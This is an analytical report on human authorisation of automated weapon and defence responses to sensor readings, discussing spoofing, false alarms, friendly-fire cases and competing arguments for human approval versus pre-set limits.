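# Human authorisation of automated responses to threats detected by sensors

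## From a sensor reading to a response: what is at issue

Automated warning and defence systems use sensor readings to infer whether something hostile or dangerous is present, then either alert people or respond by themselves. A warship's radar can trigger a missile launch, a network monitoring program can trigger the blocking of a connection, and a pressure gauge in a chemical plant can trigger an emergency shutdown. Human authorisation means that a person must approve such a response before it happens.

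Whether to require human approval would be debatable even if sensors failed only by accident. The question is harder when someone is trying to deceive the sensors. If a system fires whenever its radar shows a certain pattern, anyone who can fake that pattern has some control over when it fires.

### One radar track, from echo to missile

Late on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, in the Red Sea with an American carrier group, fired at two of the group's own F/A-18 Super Hornet jets as they came in to land. The first jet's radar track went through every stage considered here: signal, detection, track, classification, recommendation, authorisation and response.

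The signal is whatever the radar receives after it sends out a pulse, including the echo from the aircraft, echoes from waves and rain, and the receiver's own electrical noise. To detect objects, a circuit compares the strength of each return with a threshold, and any return above it becomes a point with a range and a bearing. Noise alone sometimes crosses the threshold, so tracking software links points from successive sweeps into a track with a course and a speed, and discards points that fit no plausible path. Gettysburg's radar had found a real object, although The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the radar had run with reduced coverage until shortly before the firing because the ship's helicopter was landing.

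The track was wrongly classified. Sensors do not measure hostility, so a threat classification is a judgement that something is hostile or dangerous, inferred from sensor data on speed, height and course and from whatever else helps to tell friend from enemy. Gettysburg had two such aids: Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a code, and Link 16, a data link on which ships and aircraft share their positions. Both had been failing for weeks, as Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts from the Navy's investigation, and the crew on watch did not know that IFF was down. The jets came up as "unknown", and the team in the ship's combat information centre "believed them to be enemy anti-ship cruise missiles", according to the investigation, as quoted in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s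 Eventful Deployment* (2025).

The next step is a recommendation of which target to engage, with what, and in which order. A person or a rule in the software then authorises it. On Gettysburg, the commanding officer decided to shoot. One missile destroyed the first jet, whose two crew had ejected, and another passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet.

Errors pass easily from the earlier steps in this chain to the later ones, because the later steps often use the same evidence. A single radar in the American Patriot air defence system performs surveillance, detection, classification, identification, tracking and missile guidance, according to the US Army manual *FM 44-100-2*. A false echo that is not caught in the first steps looks like an established fact in the later ones, unless another source contradicts it.

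### Where a person can stand

People can stand almost anywhere along the chain. They can set the detection threshold months beforehand, examine a doubtful track, make the classification themselves or approve the shot. The usual vocabulary covers only the last part, between classification and response:

- With a **human in the loop**, the system cannot respond until a person approves that response.
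- With a **human on the loop**, the system responds by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- With a **human out of the loop**, the system responds with no person approving or supervising the individual response.

Gettysburg had a human in the loop, but this did not help the pilots. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief gives Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone as an example of supervised automation. Its designers meant it to destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each intercept. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) describes how Israel's civil defence command has taken people out of the loop for a much milder response, a public warning that a radar detection can trigger within seconds. The same term, "out of the loop", would apply to a missile launched without human involvement, although a mistaken launch can kill people,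 whereas a false siren disturbs sleep and reduces trust somewhat.

DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, grants that these terms are appealing because they simplify. One problem with the simplification is that it leaves unclear which process counts as the loop. *Principles into Practice* uses the example of a pilot who identifies an aircraft as hostile and launches an air-to-air missile, which then finds the target with its own radar. The pilot is in the loop if the loop is the decision to launch, but nobody is if it is the missile's guidance to the target. In this report, the relevant loop is the decision to respond to a particular threat classification.

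Supervision is also useful only if the supervisor has time to intervene, which is why Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) counts some weapons as fully autonomous even though a human is technically on the loop. After the first report that Gettysburg was engaging friendly jets, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

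A machine's abilities do not determine the human's role in its decisions. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* finds that the loop terms match the Pentagon's own categories only roughly. It also discusses the Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, which can carry out an entire mission under supervision. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to make the final decision on each target. That requirement was an authorisation rule, which specifies which responses need a person's decision, who must make it, and on what evidence. Those responsible for the rule could change it without modifying the drone.

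### Four causes of a false reading

A sensor anomaly is a reading that departs from what people or software expect. Its cause is a real threat, a fault, something in nature, a harmless object that somebody misreads, or deception.

A very small fault can cause a false warning. On 3 June 1980 a display at the US Strategic Air Command showed submarine-launched missiles on their way, and bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System*, traced the false warning to a single faulty integrated circuit in the equipment that sent messages from NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. The circuit was inserting 2s where there should have been zeros.

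In 1960, a missile warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of an attack, as the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts.

In the Gettysburg case, a friend was mistaken for a threat. Another such case may be the loss of three American F-15E jets over Kuwait in March 2026, which US Central Command called an apparent friendly fire incident, according to NDTV's *From Aircraft To Lives*. The misidentified object may also be neutral. In September 2025, Danish soldiers fired at what they took for a drone, and the army has since conceded that an airliner may have been passing at the time, according to an AFP report relayed in Antena 3's *Danemarca ar fi încercat să doboare un avion de pasageri*.

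Deception includes spoofing, which means feeding a sensor a false signal that it registers as real. Jamming instead drowns out a signal so that a sensor or communication link stops working. An adversary may also steer a real object into a sensor's view. In May 2026 a NATO jet shot down a suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia, and Ukraine's foreign ministry said that Russia was deliberately redirecting such drones by electronic warfare. Defense News' *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone over Estonia* (2026) reports speculation and "some tacit official acknowledgment" supporting the claim, which fall short of proof. The radar correctly detected an approaching drone, and shooting it down was reasonable because earlier strays had hit a power plant chimney and an oil refinery in the region. But if the Ukrainian account is correct, Russia helped determine when a NATO pilot fired.

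Engineers have long treated deception as a different kind of problem from the other three. In *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, Schneier (2001) contrasts "Murphy's computer", which has to survive random errors, with "Satan's computer", which has to survive an intelligent opponent who wants it to fail repeatedly, in the worst way at the worst time. He takes the second phrase from Ross Anderson and Roger Needham.

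The plainest difference between accidental and deliberate false warnings is timing. Hart and Goldwater list four occasions between January 1979 and the summer of 1980 when misleading or ambiguous indications led American command posts to call in senior officers. If four such events fall at random over about eighty weeks, any particular week has roughly a one in twenty chance of containing one. A week of acute crisis would therefore probably pass without an accidental false warning, but an adversary who can produce one on demand can time it for that week.

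Random faults also tend to look random. The officers who dealt with the June 1980 alert dismissed it within minutes for three reasons: the sensors themselves showed no missiles, the numbers followed no sensible pattern of attack, and different command posts were seeing different things. Someone designing a fake attack would try to remove all three clues, though how far that is possible depends on the sensor. An accident in November 1979 suggests what such a fake could look like. Software written to simulate a Soviet attack got onto NORAD's live displays and looked like a real attack. Robert Gates, later the CIA's director, wrote in his memoirs that the President's national security adviser was a minute from telephoning the President when he heard that other warning systems showed no launches. The alarm ended because there was no independent corroboration, meaning confirmation from a source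 that the same fault or deception would not also affect.

The last difference is that an adversary can learn. Engineers who find a bad circuit can replace it without the next one adapting to the repair, but an adversary can send a signal, watch whether the defender's radars switch on or interceptors launch, and adjust the next attempt. Gopalaswamy and Dant raise this about Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield with sensors and interceptors in orbit. Its program manager, General Michael Guetlein, said in September 2026 that its command system could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and move towards more automation as the threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant call this a slider and ask what happens once an adversary has learned what moves it.

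### Faking a threat and hiding one

An adversary can deceive sensors in two ways, which bring quite different gains. Faked presence means producing the signs of a threat that does not exist. Hidden presence means keeping a real threat from being recognised, by burying it in noise or making it resemble something harmless.

Faking a threat makes the defender act, and the defender may then use up interceptors, hit a friend or a passer-by, or shut down a plant that was running normally. Interceptors can be expensive to use even against real targets. Gopalaswamy and Dant say that warships in the Red Sea shot down Houthi drones with interceptors that cost a hundred times more than the drones. A visible reaction can also alarm a third party. After the 1980 alerts, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet duty officers might see the American alert on their own warning systems and set off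 a "chain reaction", and the official who answered would not promise that this wouldn't happen.

An attacker can prevent a response by hiding the threat. The drone strike of January 2024 on Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, shows the harm a missed threat can do. It killed three soldiers and wounded more than 40. The attacking drone arrived as a friendly one was returning, and nobody fired an interceptor. Gopalaswamy and Dant do not claim that the attackers planned this coincidence, but an attacker who could arrange it would have good reason to do so.

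Requiring a person's approval can stop a response to a threat that is not there, but it does little about a hidden threat, because the system requests approval only after it detects something. The two tricks can also work together, since a crew that has spent a week responding to false alarms may become slower to believe a real one, or may make its equipment less sensitive.

### Moving the threshold

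Making equipment less sensitive has a price that comes from the arithmetic of detection. A false alarm is a threat classification when no threat exists, and a missed threat is a real threat that the system does not classify as one. Suppose software reduces every observation to a single score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold *t*. Then

false alarm rate = P(score > *t*, given no threat)

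missed threat rate = P(score ≤ *t*, given a threat)

Raising *t* lowers the first and raises the second. In an invented but typical case, harmless objects score 0 on average and real threats score 2, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The last column adds a perfect fake, one whose scores have the same distribution as those of a real threat.

| Threshold | Harmless objects that raise an alarm | Real threats missed | Perfect fakes that raise an alarm |
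|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% | 98% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 84% |
| 2 | 2% | 50% | 50% |

No threshold setting keeps both false alarms and missed threats low. Better sensors or processing can reduce both at once by widening the gap between the scores of real threats and those of everything else. Emch and Kirkland, in *Search Radar Automation*, describe a naval system that suppressed superfluous radar noise with no practical loss of sensitivity. Such improvements don't help against a perfect fake, which passes exactly as often as a real threat at any threshold. Fakes are rarely perfect, however, and how close they come is an empirical question.

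In 1979 and 1980 the American missile warning system used a deliberately low threshold, because its satellites had to be sensitive enough to miss no launch. Hart and Goldwater call the balance between sensitivity and false alarms "a continuing problem". In eighteen months the command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous launches, including changes to the sensors, and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. They called in senior officers four times and never reached the final stage, which would have brought in the President. A threshold that low is tolerable only if a later step rejects the false alarms with little effort. Here people did this, and they had minutes to do it and a second type of sensor to consult. How many alarms are false also depends on the base rate, meaning how common real threats are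 among everything the sensors observe.

### The question and three answers to it

Which responses to a threat classification should wait for a person's approval, when an adversary may have manufactured the evidence for it?

One view is that a person must decide on each response, at least where it can kill. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) objects to weapons that choose targets by "sensor processing rather than human inputs". A second view is that the system should be allowed to respond by itself within limits that people set in advance on place, time, target types and number of responses. The article in The Cipher Brief argues that approving every intercept in a mass drone attack can lead to more deaths than it prevents. A third view is that a person's approval gives little protection by itself, because the approver usually has the same false information as the machine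 and is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it.

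## The case for requiring a human decision

Some proponents of requiring a human decision want a person to approve each automated response. Others would accept supervision, or a limit on how many times the system may respond before it has to wait for a person. Approval and supervision differ most when the person does nothing because they are distracted, overloaded or slow, since a system that needs approval then holds its fire while a supervised one shoots.

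Four arguments support the demand, but not all of them support approval of each response.

### Faking the signal

The first argument applies to any automatic response, from launching a missile to closing a valve.

1. The system responds whenever its sensors register a certain pattern.
2. An adversary can produce that pattern.
3. So the adversary can make the system respond, and can choose when.
4. A person who has to approve each response can refuse.
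5. Therefore a person should have to approve each response.

An adversary can trigger an automated response without breaking into any software. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, uses the term "behavioral hacking" for exploiting a system's predictable behaviour to trick it into acting. One of his examples is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10% within minutes. American prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and a regulator's head of enforcement held him significantly responsible for the imbalance of orders that preceded the crash. Other research points to several causes, so his share of the damage is uncertain. But the alleged method illustrates behavioral hacking, because it involved supplying a signal that trading programs acted on.

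A fake that fools the automated system may also fool a human approver who sees only the same sensor data. If the operator approves nine fakes in ten, an attacker needs an average of 1.1 attempts to cause each false shot, hardly more than with no operator. If the operator approves one in ten, the attacker needs an average of ten attempts, and each failure gives the defender a chance to notice the attack.

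Scharre replies that people have some built-in resistance to this sort of trick. They can ignore a radio order to attack their own side, or dismiss target coordinates that turn out to be their own base. But a competent adversary would fake something more plausible, and approval then helps only if the approver knows something that the adversary has not faked. A second sensor of a different type might provide the same corroboration without a person. So the argument is strong against automatic responses to a single signal, but it does not show that the extra check has to be human.

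Where the argument applies, it supports requiring human approval rather than supervision alone when a single false response would be a disaster, because a supervisor may not discover the deception until the system fires its first shot. If a response does little harm and is easy to reverse, limiting the number of automated responses may be enough.

### One deception, many weapons

Scharre's more distinctive worry is that an entire fleet could fail at once.

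1. Copies of a system run the same software and so have the same weaknesses.
2. A deception that works on one copy will probably work on the others that meet it.
3. Automatic systems can respond many times before a person notices that something is wrong.
4. Therefore one deception can cause a great many wrong responses, unless a person is in a position to interrupt them.

People make mistakes too, but Scharre says it is extremely unlikely that thousands of people across a battlefield will all make the same one.

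A flaw shared by many machines matters even if they err no more often than people. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 batteries each have a 1% chance of firing at a friendly aircraft during a raid. On average one battery will do so, whether or not the errors are connected. If the errors are independent, the chance that ten or more batteries fire wrongly is less than one in ten million. If all the errors come from one shared flaw, there is a 1% chance that all 100 fire. An adversary who has found the flaw can trigger it deliberately, making that outcome much more likely.

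Scharre defines damage potential as the harm a failing system can do before someone corrects it. This grows with the weapon's power, rate of fire, ammunition supply and reach, and with the time before anyone can intervene. He compares weapons that home in on enemy radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely radar, and a person authorises each launch. The Harpy munition can circle over a wide area looking for radars for more than two and a half hours, and its operators may be unable to recall it. Each can destroy at most one radar. A hypothetical drone with the same seeker and several missiles could keep hitting the wrong radars until it ran out of ammunition.

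The wartime record of the Patriot system casts doubt on the claim that people err independently. On 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its crew. The software had identified the jet as an anti-radar missile, and the operator accepted the identification and authorised the shot. An Army investigation later criticised the Patriot community for "trusting the system without question". Crews who have learned the same habit and look at the same kind of display may well make the same mistake.

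Scharre grants that the operators failed to prevent the error, but thinks they kept it from being repeated. He compares the operator to the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices fall too fast, because each shot is separate and the operator can stop before the next one. He believes that a fully autonomous Patriot could have shot down far more friendly aircraft. Nobody can check that, and the record is mixed. The Army put its batteries on standby after the loss of the Tornado, but nine days later a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18. Those two shootdowns were among the system's 11 engagements in the invasion.

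Even at its strongest, this argument requires only that somebody can interrupt a series of shots, not that a person approves each one. Supervision meets this requirement if the supervisor has enough time, and so does a launcher that stops after two shots and waits for permission to continue. Such a limit must apply to the total number of shots across the whole force, because a hundred launchers with two shots each can still make 200 mistakes. For this reason, Scharre tells militaries to consider the combined damage that every copy in operation could do.

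### What the sensor does not carry

The third argument concerns the quality of the decision.

1. Whether a response is right often depends on facts that the sensors do not record, or that the software cannot interpret.
2. A person may know those facts, and can decline to act because of them.
3. Nobody can write all of them into the software beforehand.
4. Therefore a person should decide, and should do so close to the moment of the response.

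Scharre retells a clear example from the Kosovo war. On 17 April 1999 the crew of an American F-15E was using the picture from a bomb's infrared camera to steer it towards coordinates given for a Serbian mobile radar. Twelve seconds before impact the picture sharpened and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field. The recording later showed an Orthodox church and no identifiable radar. The camera had captured the church, but a person had to recognise that a church was a reason to stop. In the Soviet false alarm of 1983, the duty officer similarly doubted the warning partly because a first strike with only five missiles made no sense.

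The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, makes this argument on legal grounds. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), these rules presuppose human judgement about the particular situation. An autonomous weapon fires when something matches a stored target profile, such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. It is illegal to attack a soldier who has just been wounded or is surrendering, but that soldier may still match the profile. A civilian bus that carried troops in the morning may be back in civilian use by the afternoon.

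People with plenty of context still make mistakes. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes commanding a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Intercepted radio messages said that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. The context made the mistake more convincing because each report fitted what everyone already expected.

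Ramos nevertheless wants people to keep the decision. He thinks software that combined the reports and pointed out contradictions might have helped him, and he takes this as a reason to give the decision-maker better information. He argues that no amount of data will replace judgement in close combat on the ground, but that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace. He therefore concedes a lot on air and missile defence, which operates in those places.

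That may even be too large a concession. The Gettysburg's targets were jets returning to their own carrier. This was the most relevant kind of context, and it concerned structured airspace. However, the people who decided to fire failed to take it into account.

The April 2026 proposal from ARI, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, adds that people can recognise attacks on software that the software misses. Researchers have put strips of tape on a stop sign and made an image-recognition program read it as a speed limit sign, though a human driver would still see a stop sign. This argument is persuasive for cameras but much less so for radar, where the operator usually sees only a symbol drawn by the software and has no image to check it against. ARI also warns that adversaries could corrupt the data from which a program learns, and says an operator could not notice this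 in real time.

So the context argument supports giving someone both the power to refuse shortly before the harm occurs and information that the machine lacks or cannot interpret. Approval of each response can provide this, and so can supervision if there is time. The F-15E crew, for example, had already released their bomb when they used the chance to abort. A limit on the number of responses does not provide it, because the first response within the limit may be the one that hits the church.

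### Someone answerable

The last argument would hold even if machines classified threats better than people.

1. Whenever someone decides to harm a person, somebody must be answerable for that decision.
2. A machine cannot be answerable.
3. If a system selects the target and the moment, no person has decided on that particular harm.
4. Therefore a person must make the decision.

Governments have accepted the second premise. In 2019, states in talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) affirmed that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", a principle quoted in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020). Ramos's conduct is an example of human accountability. As soon as he heard of the error, he told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

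The third premise is the weak one, and the ICRC itself gives a reason to doubt it. The ICRC says a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, even when the weapon then finds its own target. A commander who switches a battery to automatic has made a decision and can be held accountable for it.

The ICRC argues that because the commander will not know who or what will trigger each strike, or exactly when and where, he or she must judge in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active. That is feasible only if the limits are tight enough to leave few possibilities. The judgement must also cover reasonably foreseeable changes in circumstances. The ICRC lists spoofing and hacking among the dangers that make autonomous weapons less reliable in war than in peacetime, so a commander could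 hardly claim afterwards that a false signal was unforeseeable.

On this reading, answerability requires a named person to set limits in advance. Requiring a person to approve each response goes further and may add little, because an operator with a few seconds to press a button can be blamed without having made a real decision. The argument from answerability is also weak where the response harms nobody, as when a program blocks a network connection. The argument about faked signals still applies in such cases.

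### How far the holders of this view go

The ICRC, the best-known advocate of human control over weapons, does not ask for a person to approve each strike. It wants a treaty that bans two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. For all others, it wants limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of use, as well as human supervision and the means to intervene in time. In August 2026, an ICRC official stressed that the organisation was not calling for a ban on all autonomous weapons (Al-Monitor, 2026). Under its proposals, navies could keep ships' guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles while a person supervises.

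The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks governments to add two provisions that their current draft lacks. One is the ban on weapons that target people. The other would limit autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships, because these are much less likely than a bus to have become civilian by the time the weapon strikes.

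This second provision protects better against changing circumstances than against deception. The weapon relies on its sensors to identify a missile, so an adversary who can make an airliner look like one can get round the limit. Limits on place, time and number do not depend on what the target looks like. The ICRC's further demand, that autonomous weapons operate only where no civilians are present, would therefore do more to protect the airliner. Neither provision would do much to protect a friendly fighter jet, which is a military object whichever side it belongs to.

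The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts in robotics, law, philosophy and related fields, was founded in 2009 and has argued at the UN for a ban on weapons that select and engage targets without human oversight. In a working paper for the group, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adapt a scale devised by ICRAC's chair, Noel Sharkey. The scale is useful here because it distinguishes levels between full human control and full autonomy. At the highest level, a person selects the target and starts the attack. At the next level, a program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them. The three lower levels correspond to having a human in, on and out of the loop.

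Approving a single target and choosing among several both put a human in the loop, but a person can approve by just saying yes, while choosing requires comparing the candidates. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose rules that fix the legally required level of human control for each use of a weapon, depending on such things as where the weapon operates and how it performs its task. A stricter version makes the higher levels the default and allows exceptions only for particular weapons and uses on which states have agreed.

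ARI comes closest to demanding approval of each response. It argues that supervision fails in practice because automation bias and lack of time lead supervisors to approve whatever the system proposes. It therefore asks the US Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. Before winning a contract, manufacturers would also have to document what data their systems were trained on, how the systems fail and what they should not be used for.

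ARI bases the five-second figure on research into how quickly people grasp a situation, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. According to ARI's summary, people understand almost nothing useful in under three seconds and gain little more after about seven. ARI calls its figure a conservative minimum and says that operators also need training and better displays. But the same proposal claims that when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, there is no meaningful difference between automatic and manual control, which seems to conflict with the five-second figure. The two are compatible if the ten seconds cover the whole engagement and the five cover only the operator's share, but ARI does not say so.

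A bigger limitation is that the proposal entirely exempts time-critical defensive systems. Scharre, too, accepts that attacks by many rockets or missiles at once can overwhelm human operators, and notes that at least 30 countries have defences that can fire under supervision without waiting for approval. ARI's exemption would probably cover a ship's last-ditch gun or a missile battery under mass attack, although such weapons respond to the kind of sensor signal that an adversary might fake.

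## The case for automatic response within limits set in advance

Defenders of automatic response mostly agree that people should decide when to use force, but they differ from advocates of approval over when people must make that decision. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published by the think tank Center for a New American Security, former US deputy secretary of defense Robert Work argues that a person must decide to start any sequence of actions that may kill. Switching on a weapon that finds its own targets counts, in his view, as such a decision. The weapon may then finish the sequence without further oversight, provided it stays within the limits people have set on its targets, area and time. Whether anyone approves or supervises the later steps depends on the circumstances.

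### How many seconds a person has

The most familiar argument for this view is that people are too slow. How slow is too slow depends on a subtraction:

time for a person = distance ÷ closing speed − time to detect and track − time to intercept

The distance runs from where the missile is first detected to the last point at which destroying it still protects the target. Suppose, with invented but plausible figures, that a ship's radar first picks up a low-flying missile 30 km away and that the ship must destroy it at least 3 km out. The radar and its software need 8 seconds to detect the missile and establish a firm track. An interceptor needs 3 seconds to leave the launcher and then travels at 1 km per second, so it reaches the 3 km point 6 seconds after the order to fire.

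| | Fast missile (900 metres per second) | Slow missile (300 metres per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Time to cover the 27 km | 30 s | 90 s |
| Less detection and tracking | 8 s | 8 s |
| Less launch and flight of the interceptor | 6 s | 6 s |
| Left for a person | 16 s | 76 s |
| Left for each of eight missiles arriving together, with one approver | 2 s | 9.5 s |

Sixteen seconds is three times the minimum that ARI wants Congress to require, so a single fast missile does not rule out human approval. But an interceptor fired at the last moment would meet the missile 3 km away, with no chance of a second try if it missed. One fired as soon as the track was firm would meet it between 10 and 11 km away.

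The salvo is the harder case. It leaves the officer two seconds per missile, well below ARI's minimum. If the officer insists on five seconds for each, they get through three missiles, and the ship never fires at the other five. The problem is the rate of arrival more than the number of missiles, since the same officer could just keep up with eight that arrived five seconds apart.

Armed forces have accepted this reasoning for decades. CNAS describes how the Patriot and the Navy's Aegis system acquired automatic modes for raids that would overwhelm their operators. Operators can quickly retake control of both systems, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the same airspace, as the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 showed. Work also gives the example of an American bomb that releases 40 small munitions, each of which finds its own armoured vehicle within seconds, so that approving every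 strike would take 40 operators.

Most of the numbers in the time argument depend on choices about equipment, staffing and procedure, which weakens it. An airborne radar that saw the fast missile at 60 km would leave a person 49 seconds instead of 16. Four officers sharing the salvo would have eight seconds for each missile. Or one officer could spend the full 16 seconds deciding whether the raid is real and, if so, approve fire against all eight tracks together. A person could then still refuse to fire at the point where deception is most likely to matter, but might overlook a friendly aircraft among the eight. The time argument is therefore a reason against requiring approval for every shot in a dense raid, but not against requiring approval for the defence as a whole.

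A crew that switches to automatic whenever the screen fills up is also open to deception. An adversary who can create false tracks can fill the screen and so remove the person whose job was to question them. A cap on the number of shots would limit the waste, but in a real raid it would also leave some missiles without a response.

### When the link fails

A ship's officer sits a few metres from the controls, but someone directing a drone 20 km away depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam. If the drone may act only with permission, jamming the link stops it from acting. A permission rule meant to protect against one form of deception therefore gives the enemy another way to control the system.

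Most of the evidence on this point comes from Ukraine. Russia and Ukraine have been working since at least mid-2023 on drones that memorise an image of a target and follow it, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), a Washington research group. Ukraine wanted them because drones kept losing contact with their operators before reaching the target. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* reports that a team of Estonian engineers found jamming had made a carefully tuned device obsolete within three months. The team then moved on to a drone that navigates by camera and can continue when every radio and satellite navigation link is jammed.

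Ukraine says that its June 2025 attack on Russian air bases, which used drones hidden in trucks, hit 41 aircraft. It also says that some drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route, with warheads that activated automatically on detecting a target. The news agency UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* repeats the claim. If it is accurate, people fixed the route and the kind of target beforehand and those drones then carried out the attack on their own, which is very close to the arrangement this view defends. But this is Ukraine's own account of its success, and Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* noted at the time, citing the Institute for the Study of War, that neither side was yet fielding AI drones at scale.

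Ukrainian units routinely use a more modest form of automation. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, described it in a 2026 interview with the same outlet, relayed by UNIAN and by El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. The operator finds and marks a target, and the software then keeps the drone pointed at it, even if jamming cuts the video or the command link in the last seconds. The link can also fail without jamming. Some drones communicate by Starlink satellite terminal, and a steep dive can turn the antenna away from the satellite. CEPA's *Ukraine’s AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* describes such a strike at the front, in which a commander ordered an attack on a vehicle and the drone stayed locked on although its link was patchy.

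Suppliers can also interrupt a link. In October 2026 some Ukrainian air defence units reported intercepting about 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, but restrictions on American satellite services exposed how much Ukraine relied on those services, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026).

Nearly all this evidence is about finishing an attack that a person has begun. Zhluktenko says that every system now on the battlefield keeps a human in the loop to a considerable degree. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, likewise reports that people still fly the drones by hand until the final stretch, and doubts that armies would want full autonomy. Defence against drones divides the work in much the same way. 24 Kanal's *Несмотря на то, что россияне подавляют связь* reports that, according to Ukraine's defence ministry,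 existing technology can automate up to 95% of the interception cycle, leaving the operator to choose the target. The Octopus interceptor's designers intended to go further. The Ukrainian record is therefore good evidence for letting a system complete an approved response after losing contact, but much weaker evidence for letting it begin a new one.

The danger also lies in letting a system begin new engagements after it loses its link. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a drone sent 200 km on its own could suffer an error on the way and threaten friendly forces or civilians. If a system is allowed to act alone whenever its link fails, an adversary could also jam the link and then present a false target while no human can check it. A battery whose crew is connected by cable has much less need to take this risk, so the case for automatic response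 based on lost links is strongest for mobile, remote weapons and weak for fixed defences.

### Judgement before the fight

Even when there is time for a person to authorise a response and the communications link holds, some writers would still prefer people to make the important decisions in advance, because they think people make them better then.

The American CAPTOR mine shows how people can decide in advance when a weapon will fire. Fielded in 1979, this deep-water mine held a torpedo and released it automatically when it detected a hostile submarine. CNAS considers the risk of a wrong attack extremely low because of precautions taken beforehand. The mine responded to only one type of sound and not to surface ships, it was laid at a depth where there were no civilian objects, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were. Someone who imitated a Soviet submarine well enough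 could have made the mine waste its torpedo, but these limits would have made it hard to trick the mine into hitting anyone innocent.

The second weapon, LOCAAS, was a small flying munition that could travel 70 miles and search an area of 62 square miles for missile launchers. It worked in tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders worried about mistaken attacks as the search grew larger or longer. A data link would have let a person intervene, but it would have added cost and a new vulnerability. Work treats this as proof that setting limits involves real judgement, since the Pentagon sometimes decided against fielding a weapon. That is a fair point, but the case also shows that few situations are as simple as the deep ocean.

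Heller, a professor of international law, argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that critics of these weapons compare machines with a soldier who sees accurately and reasons calmly, and that no such soldier exists. He draws on decades of psychological research. In one experiment, operators of the Patriot system watched aircraft appear one at a time and decided whether to attack. Each aircraft behaved in some ways like a friend and in others like an enemy. The earlier the misleading behaviour came, the more likely the operators were to rely on it, and later accurate information did not correct them. A study of anti-air warfare officers found that they were also influenced by the order of information, and that they neglected base rates and the reliability of each source. Experienced officers did no better than trainees.

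Those two results suggest that an adversary who supplies a false cue first will find the approver much easier to deceive. Fatigue makes things worse. Heller cites a study in which 59% of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people not positively identified as combatants. The people who program and activate a weapon, by contrast, decide "in the cooler moments before combat begins", with time to deliberate and to check how the weapon has performed. Heller would require them to certify beforehand that a weapon can do a given task at least as well as soldiers can, and would drop the demand for control during the fight.

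Heller is more persuasive about people than about machines. He accuses his opponents of idealising the soldier, but his own conclusion depends on weapons that do not exist yet, which he says will comply with the law of war better than soldiers do; he calls this "only a matter of time". Much of his evidence comes from tired people with rifles or students in laboratories. The air defence experiments are the most relevant here. They show that operators weigh conflicting cues badly, but they do not show that software would weigh a deliberately false cue any better.

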